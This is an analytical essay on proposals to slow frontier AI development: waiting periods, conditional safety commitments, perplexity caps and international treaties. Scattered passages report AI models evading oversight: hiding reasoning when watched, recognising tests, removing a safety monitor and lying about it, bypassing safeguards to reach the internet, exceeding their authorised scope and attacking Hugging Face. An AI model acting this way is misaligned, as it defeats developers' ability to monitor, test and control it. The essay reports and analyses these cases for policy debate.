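Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of each November measure. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day rule would delay these milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

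These figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies that improve their models in small steps might avoid much of the delay. The forecasting model's inputs are partly the forecasters' own judgments, and their median dates for AI that can fully automate software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030.

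The small effect of the training delay is plausible, because the delay holds up one stage of work while the rest continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, which is little indication of how much time it gives everyone else.

Even the proposed law would provide less than half a year of delay unless the agency lengthened the wait, which is short of the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. McAleese guessed that a year of safety research lowers the transition risk by one percentage point. At that rate, a five-month delay that carried through to superintelligence would lower the risk by about 0.4 points, while his estimate for dangerous new technologies implies about 0.035 points of added background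 risk. The benefit would outweigh the added risk, but it would be small. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

### Overhang and stalled safety research

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) is a well-known case against a pause. She argued that a halt would also stall safety research, because researchers learn by working with the most advanced systems. She also argued that a halt would create an overhang, so capabilities would jump when it ended and people would have less time to respond than under steady development.

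According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a jump requires that the restriction end suddenly or companies evade it, and that progress can then catch up to roughly where it would have been. A short waiting period leaves little to catch up on, because it ends separately for each model. If a government repealed the rule, companies would immediately gain only the models from the past two or three months.

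Compute caps carry more of this danger because the chips remain. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international agreement would leave a large stock of computing power that could drive a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. A government can reduce this problem by loosening a cap gradually. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof prefers caps that rise over time to an absolute pause, partly because nobody knows in advance when a pause would be most useful. The post also combines a hard cap on research compute with a tax that rises as companies approach the cap.

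Belrose's point about stalled research is a weaker objection to the 14-day rule, which lets safety researchers use a new model before their colleagues may use it to build the next one, than to a nine-month rule without such an exemption. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal worried that capabilities would build up in the meantime without real-world feedback on alignment. But an exemption is hard to limit to safety, because much safety research also makes models more capable. The group would therefore require companies to publish most of the code and results from their exempt work, so that a company using the exemption to get ahead would be paying for research its competitors could copy.

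### Temporary measures that last too long

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that moratoriums on technologies tend either to end quickly or to become lasting bans. He thought a lasting ban on AI would probably do more harm than good. Anyone who counts the deaths that superintelligence might prevent has a strong reason to share this concern.

A waiting period has an end date for each model, so it is less likely than an open-ended halt to become permanent, but the agency's power to extend it weakens this advantage. An agency that faced blame for an accident, but none for a delayed cure, could keep extending a 90-day period. Congress could set a maximum length, or make each extension lapse unless the agency justified it again. Either limit would also restrict the agency if it found that a model needed years of study.

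Bostrom's list of ways a pause can do harm includes an economic slump that makes people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over resources, and longer exposure to background risk and the dangers of existing AI. The slump is a serious objection to shutting down the industry, but it hardly applies to waiting periods and training delays. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could still use present models if companies stopped building stronger ones. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Over five months, the longer exposure amounts to the 0.035 points calculated above, plus whatever harm people do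 with existing AI in that time. Other entries on the list describe pauses that fail to achieve their purpose, which is a reason to design a pause carefully.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, because governments might regulate badly. They still want the government to prepare, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

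### Rivals who do not slow down

A slowdown by one company protects nobody if another takes its place. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. An agreement among the companies would remove that pressure, but the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law could treat such a deal as a conspiracy to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A waiting period required by law avoids this problem because it binds every American frontier developer at once.

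A delay in the United States would not bind China. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones, so a five-month delay would use up most of the gap if Chinese companies kept their present speed. But they would probably slow down too, because much of their speed comes from following American work, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk estimates that without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely.

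The United States would probably keep its lead after a delay of a few months, though the estimates behind this conclusion rest on thin evidence about how much Chinese companies copy. During the waiting period, a company may sell a new model to the public but may not legally use it to build the next one, so Chinese developers could learn from the model before its maker does. Keeping the model off the market during the wait would prevent this, but the company would lose some revenue.

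In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian doubts that the size of the US lead will determine whether the country slows AI development. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Current policy seems to be based on the idea that a larger lead is always better. On that view, no lead would ever be large enough to give up part of it for safety. A government that wants to use its lead this way would have to say in advance how much of it to give up.

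### Delays that no outsider can check

As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Tech Trenches adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the October filing for its stock market listing. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, since false statements to investors carry legal risk. It doesn't show whether the time made the next model safer, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

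The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and it has not promised to publish a record of which projects used a new model. The 14 days begin when training ends, which can be hard to determine, as the reader who worried about missing feedback also told the AI Futures Project. A developer that keeps adjusting a model could choose its own starting date.

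Evaluators working inside the company could check both if they had access to its computing records. METR's stay at Anthropic suggests that such access is practical, but it was voluntary, and a company could withdraw it once the findings threatened to delay a valuable model. The law guarantees access for bank examiners. AI evaluators would need the same guarantee, which in the United States would require an act of Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin says an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

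## Conditional development: no further step without proven safeguards

Under conditional development, developers may pass a stated level of capability only once they have shown that stated safeguards work. A waiting period, by contrast, ends on schedule whether or not anyone has made the model safer. Conditional development causes no delay if the safeguards are ready, but it could stop developers at that level for decades if nobody can build them.

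### How an if-then commitment works

Developers often call such a promise an if-then commitment. It works in four steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as guiding someone with a basic science degree through the making of a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that capability, during training as well as before release.
3. It states in advance what safeguards such a model needs. These might be filters that block questions about weapons, and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model.
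4. If a model has the capability and the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops until they are.

Developers test models only at intervals, so the threshold for pausing has to be set below the level of capability that would be dangerous. One 2023 proposal was to pause once a model could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help.

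At that time, supporters of conditional pauses were mostly opposing an immediate halt to developing any system more powerful than GPT-4. They argued, as Amodei has since, that a pause would do more good later. They also expected wider support for a conditional pause because companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. They conceded that a conditional rule is harder to explain to the public and easier to game.

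OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a capability threshold, test it against safety standards and restrict its deployment. Below the threshold, companies would need no licence or audit.

### Anthropic's pledge and why the company dropped it

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, except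 in an emergency in which a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In a 2024 revision, it added that it might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, since its own models would then add little risk.

The policy has affected at least one release. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level 3 threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with level 3 safeguards. Because those safeguards were ready, the company did not have to pause.

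Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no company could meet some of the higher security requirements alone, and that governments had not followed with their own rules. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

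The argument about competitors is strong, but it implies that a single company will keep such a pledge only while doing so requires little sacrifice. The argument about ambiguous tests is weaker, because a developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has reason to be more cautious. Anthropic itself had reasoned this way about Opus 4.

Amodei's proposed law would apply this condition to every American frontier developer. As Lifland quotes it, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models. The government's power to block models would extend to training runs and internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

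### OpenAI's two limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to share common standards. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, which makes the proposal an if-then commitment for the whole industry.

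Altman and Brockman also want to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. They could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress first, and calls the eventual gap between people and machines "a very deep question".

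People who hope that superintelligence will cure ageing would lose more from the relative limit than from the thresholds, because a developer with excellent evidence could pass any number of thresholds but would still have to stop at the limit. How much medicine would be lost depends on whether the cures need a system far beyond human understanding, which nobody knows.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

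Either rule requires a measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ".

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers take text that the model did not see in training and record the probability *p*ᵢ it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, is

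*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Lower scores mean better predictions.

A week before Altman and Brockman's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, where learning to predict the data amounts to learning to compress it, and that later techniques draw out and direct what pretraining produces. He also published OpenAI's scores, which the company measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training.

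The log-perplexities and abilities in the table below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle columns are conversions that assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
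| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | About 50% | More expected, of unknown kind |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki admits that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling.

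A perplexity limit differs from the four steps above because nobody has to name the danger in advance. That makes any particular number hard to justify. Unlike a list of dangerous capabilities, though, the limit gives some protection against abilities that no one thought to test for.

A larger weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect most of the improvements developers make after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from later training and from models that reason before answering.

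Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to measure how much progress would continue in this way despite a cap. It studies reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capabilities index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that result holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress, so that two years of progress would take a little under four. Ivanov is unsure that it does hold, and a cap would also encourage companies to spend more on later training, which would make the slowdown smaller.

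Companies' scores are also hard to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the scores directly comparable. An outside body could reduce the problem by keeping a secret test set and scoring models per character instead of per token. But a developer could still stay under a limit measured on code by training on less code, without making its model much weaker at anything else.

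### Monitorability as the first condition

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. The main tool today is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which other models scan for signs of misconduct.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is getting less reliable. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September, wrote down much less when testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Pachocki's example of sufficient progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects AI to help with this work, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the advances in pretraining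 that AI may bring about as soon as 2027.

Monitorability is a sensible first condition, since developers who cannot see what a model is doing have little reason to trust their other evidence about it. The proposal is still an outline, though, and no developer could yet tell whether it had met the condition. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman's post did not fill those gaps. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post also did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it.

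### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that failed

OpenAI had already abandoned the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own tests, in late September, just before its developer conference. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters, summarising the same report, added that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188* that OpenAI offered customers a much cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

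That is an example of a safety condition being applied, at some loss to the company. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. But the test failure stopped a release without stopping the development of stronger models. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

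Earlier in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite inconclusive test results. Rodriguez says that the model could tell it was being tested around half the time, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. The model kept off the market that month had bad test results.

### A prohibition until there is consensus

The strictest version of conditional development is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they define as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want governments to keep the prohibition at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control,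 and until the public strongly supports building it.

The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people have signed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed when it was published.

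In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation, and 73% wanted strong regulation. The 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence under conditions and people who would refuse it outright, so it measures support for a prohibition now and gives little indication of how many would ever agree to lift it. The sponsor also had a position to promote, and the survey covered only the United States.

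The public condition would largely meet Häggström's objection that nobody has asked for humanity's consent. The scientific condition is harder to apply. The statement names no body that would declare a consensus, and researchers may struggle to agree that a superintelligence is controllable when none exists to study. Evidence from weaker systems would help, but people who doubt that it applies to superintelligence could withhold their agreement indefinitely.

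At the rates McAleese guessed, a 20-year prohibition would add about 1.7 percentage points of background risk and reduce the transition risk by 20 points, provided that safety research kept its pace without more advanced models. Anyone who counts deaths from ageing, as Bostrom does, will find the wait far more harmful.

### Whether safety cases can bear the weight

Every version of this approach eventually depends on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. Alek Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project in 2026, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that safety cases cannot yet serve this purpose for AI.

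He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. Even a perfect detector of dangerous deployments would not be enough, because someone could steal a model, or the methods for building it, before the model was deployed. Promises to stop later also do little to persuade rivals, and a sudden pause leaves little time for diplomacy. Companies might even deploy and test their models less, for fear of what they would find.

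Several of these objections apply to a rule that blocks only deployment, which is how Westover defines his target. Amodei's proposal covers training, internal use and security, and a perplexity limit would apply before anyone used the model. The point about diplomacy still applies to both of these proposals.

Westover's other main objection, which is more damaging, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to sign off, and dangerous development could continue with official approval.

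A rough calculation supports him. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is dangerous and wants to reduce it to 1%. The evidence must then be about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If a safe model always passes, and a dangerous model passes only when it recognises the test, which happens half the time, then a safe model is only twice as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so one pass lowers the suspicion to 11%. Five passes would bring it below 1%, but only if the model's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others. If it always recognises certain kinds of test, repeating them adds no evidence.

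Amodei is more hopeful because he thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He does not see AI risk as a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Neither this record nor Amodei's argument shows that the same methods will work on a system much more capable than its examiners.

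Westover wants simple limits first, such as a six-month lag before companies may use new models in AI research, while scientists work out how to assess the risks properly. After that he would seek an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. But someone would have to decide when that science exists, so his plan only postpones the need for a trustworthy judgement. Postponing it is still useful, because auditors can enforce a lag long before they can evaluate a superintelligence.

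### Who judges the evidence

At present, developers usually judge the safety of their own models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent. American regulators had left much of the plane's safety certification to Boeing employees. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and 346 people died in two crashes.

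The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a small move away from self-assessment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. Mowshowitz notes that the accord also gave the companies a go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards, and called for evaluators inside the companies. Trump describes the accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. His approval also does not change the antitrust law that makes agreements between the companies risky.

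An external auditor can also have an interest in passing a model if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies collected fees from the issuers of mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many that failed. A public agency could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors and collecting the fees. But a government that wants to stay ahead of China may be reluctant to block its country's best model, and Westover worries that regulators could favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Lifland expects such disputes, but he would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

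Business Standard notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks, and that California and New York have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. None of these laws limits how fast models may improve themselves. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with his proposed law. Liability gives them a reason to be honest about ordinary accidents, but no court could award damages after human extinction.

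Much also depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Amodei would let the government block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", so officials would need grounds for thinking it dangerous. Westover fears that tests will often fail to provide those grounds even when the danger is real. OpenAI's proposal instead requires the developer to demonstrate that the safeguards are sufficient. Read strictly, that rule would have kept GPT-6 Astra off the market because its tests were inconclusive.

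## An agreed international slowdown: AI 2040 and the MIRI draft treaty

The United States can slow down alone only while its lead over China lasts, and even a joint pause with China would need enforcement in other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that without such enforcement, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and proposes a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly decades.

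The AI Futures Project instead wants the United States and China to slow down together for about ten years while AI continues to improve and spread. Its plan and the MIRI draft treaty both begin with an agreement between those two governments and rely on counting the same chips.

### Plan A: slower, with growth

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of how AI development could go well. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group calls the new one a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, and that everyone else behaves as the group thinks they really would, including cheating when it benefits them.

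Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains most of the stages:

1. In the late 2020s, the two governments declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs while they negotiate. People can still use existing models.
2. In the early 2030s, companies resume training in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and the same rate.
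3. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops at about the level of the best human experts. Very large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment and on most other problems.
4. Around 2040, if researchers are certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear launches. Superintelligence follows.

The third stage can continue indefinitely, and until alignment is solved, safety rests mainly on confinement. The AIs work in data centres with too little bandwidth to leak their own weights, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The blog post acknowledges that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. The ceiling therefore has to be set correctly, but regulators would have the same difficulty measuring capability that affects OpenAI's perplexity limit. The scenario leaves little room for error, because its default forecast,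 which assumes no deal, puts only two months between expert-level AI and superintelligence.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres. Customers' conversations would stay private. The group advises against releasing the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could build on them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, described the economy of the 2030s to Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, after which governments cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting and trading computing power. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone receives a dividend, which according to the blog post rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This 64-fold increase is far more than the economy could grow under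 the cap, because the dividend follows the production of computing power instead of total output. It is therefore a poor measure of living standards. Growth on this scale would need robots as well as software, and one sympathetic reader complained that the group had not explained its robotics forecasts in enough detail.

Thomas Larsen, another author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

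### The MIRI draft: a halt

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They doubt that anyone will solve alignment within a few years, or that we could trust early general AI to solve it. Their treaty would halt advances in AI capabilities before AI can automate AI research.

The treaty's main limit is on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal.

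The treaty also bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the banned level, so cheating with a private cluster small enough to be allowed would be slow.

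The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it unavoidable. They expect enforcement to be manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods.

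A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement and could admit other countries. Members would cut off chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join. If one of those countries worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project. The draft doesn't rule out force, so governments would have to decide before signing whether they would risk a war over a data centre.

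The halt could end once alignment research had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that its methods worked. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

MIRI researchers had already compared a halt with three other responses to advanced AI: an American national project aimed at global dominance, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They concluded that a halt was the most credible way to avoid extinction. That ranking depends heavily on their view that alignment is very hard. Someone who expects current alignment methods to keep working would have less reason to accept decades of delay.

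### What AI people could still use

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Allowed | Allowed |
| New general models | Allowed up to the level of the best human experts | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, monitored from 10^22 |
| Narrow AI | Allowed | Encouraged where it is safe |
| Research on better general AI | Continues in public, with slower progress on algorithms | Banned |
| Computing power | Grows in jointly monitored data centres | Stays, with inspectors watching its use |
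| Superintelligence | About 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved | Possibly decades away |

Plan A would preserve much more of AI's protective value than the MIRI draft. Expert-level AI could work on vaccines and cures, and on dangers that nobody has yet foreseen, which make up a large part of Ord's estimate of the risks apart from AI. Under the MIRI draft, people would have today's models and narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars. Many more people would die of old age and disease before superintelligence arrived, which would matter a lot to anyone who shares Bostrom's concern for the living.

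The extinction risk added by delay looks smaller. At McAleese's rates, ten more years of background risk add about 0.9 percentage points and thirty years add about 2.6. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions, so a fall to 15% would be a reduction of at least 35 points. Even a tenth of that reduction would exceed the risk added by either delay.

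Plan A would change background risk, however, because billions of expert AIs could speed up dangerous biology along with medicine. The scenario deals with this by confining the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, which adds a second large inspection system.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their draft treaty, which controls training and so assumes that no existing model is dangerous to run. If one were, governments would also need far more intrusive measures to control how people use it. Their assumption has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

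### Whether states have to race

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes the claim that countries must race because none can let another build superintelligence first. It argues that racing is not in any state's own interest, because it increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves too little time for safety research. Winning may also be worth less than supporters think, because the winner might be unable to dominate everyone else. Cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could provide most of the benefits with much less risk.

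A small calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 to a state and a safe, shared superintelligence is worth 1. The risk of extinction is Kokotajlo's 15% if both sides slow down, and 50% if either races. A state that survives but loses the race gets 0.2, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. Apart from the risks, these values are invented for illustration.

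| Choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Race, with victory worth 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Race, with victory worth 2 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

If victory is worth 1.5, a state does best by slowing down when its rival does and racing when its rival races. It needs assurance that its rival will slow down, which inspections can provide. If victory is worth more than 1.7, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.55 when they could have had 0.85. An agreement can still help them, but only if cheating is likely to fail.

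The usual reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that a rival may gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on everyone else. The 0.10 in the table reflects that fear. The fear is a good reason not to slow down while simply trusting rivals to do the same, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse an agreement that lets each side see what the other is doing.

China has an additional reason to agree. AI 2040 projects that it will be behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up a lead, which makes its consent harder to explain unless American leaders fear losing control of their own AI.

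### Sabotage as deterrence

States might also restrain one another without a treaty. Under a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state would sabotage any rival AI project that threatened its security, and the expectation of sabotage would deter them all from attempting one.

The table suggests that sabotage deters racing only if it leaves the racer worse off than slowing down would have. If victory is worth 2 and sabotage stops half of all attempts, racing is still the better choice unless a sabotaged attempt leaves the racer with less than 0.70, well below the 0.85 it would have had by slowing down. If sabotage merely restored the previous situation, a state would lose nothing by trying to cheat. But a punishment severe enough to deter a nuclear power could start the war it was supposed to prevent, and a state might mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project.

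Under Plan A, new American data centres would go in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own centres to stop the other from seizing them. Kokotajlo wants this to limit the overhang, since a resumed race could otherwise start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. If the destruction failed, the race could resume at a faster pace than before Plan A.

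### Finding the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors in the factories can track new chips to their buyers. Existing chips are harder to trace, but most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city. The AI Futures Project thinks sales records and other methods could trace 98.5% of them. Both governments would then move the chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors could check how they are used.

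Kokotajlo estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost under ten billion dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The technology would take a year or two to get ready. Scher and colleagues are less willing to rely on devices. They say methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage and owners could decline to update them, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access.

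Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to check compliance with international AI agreements and argues that research now would make later checks cheaper and less likely to expose state secrets. Harack is more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, where he expects severe political obstacles. A limit on large training runs is much easier to verify because the hardware stays in one place.

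Even good monitoring produces evidence that people have to interpret. Officials would have to decide whether a discrepancy of a few thousand chips came from a clerical error or a secret project, and their governments might have reasons to prefer one answer.

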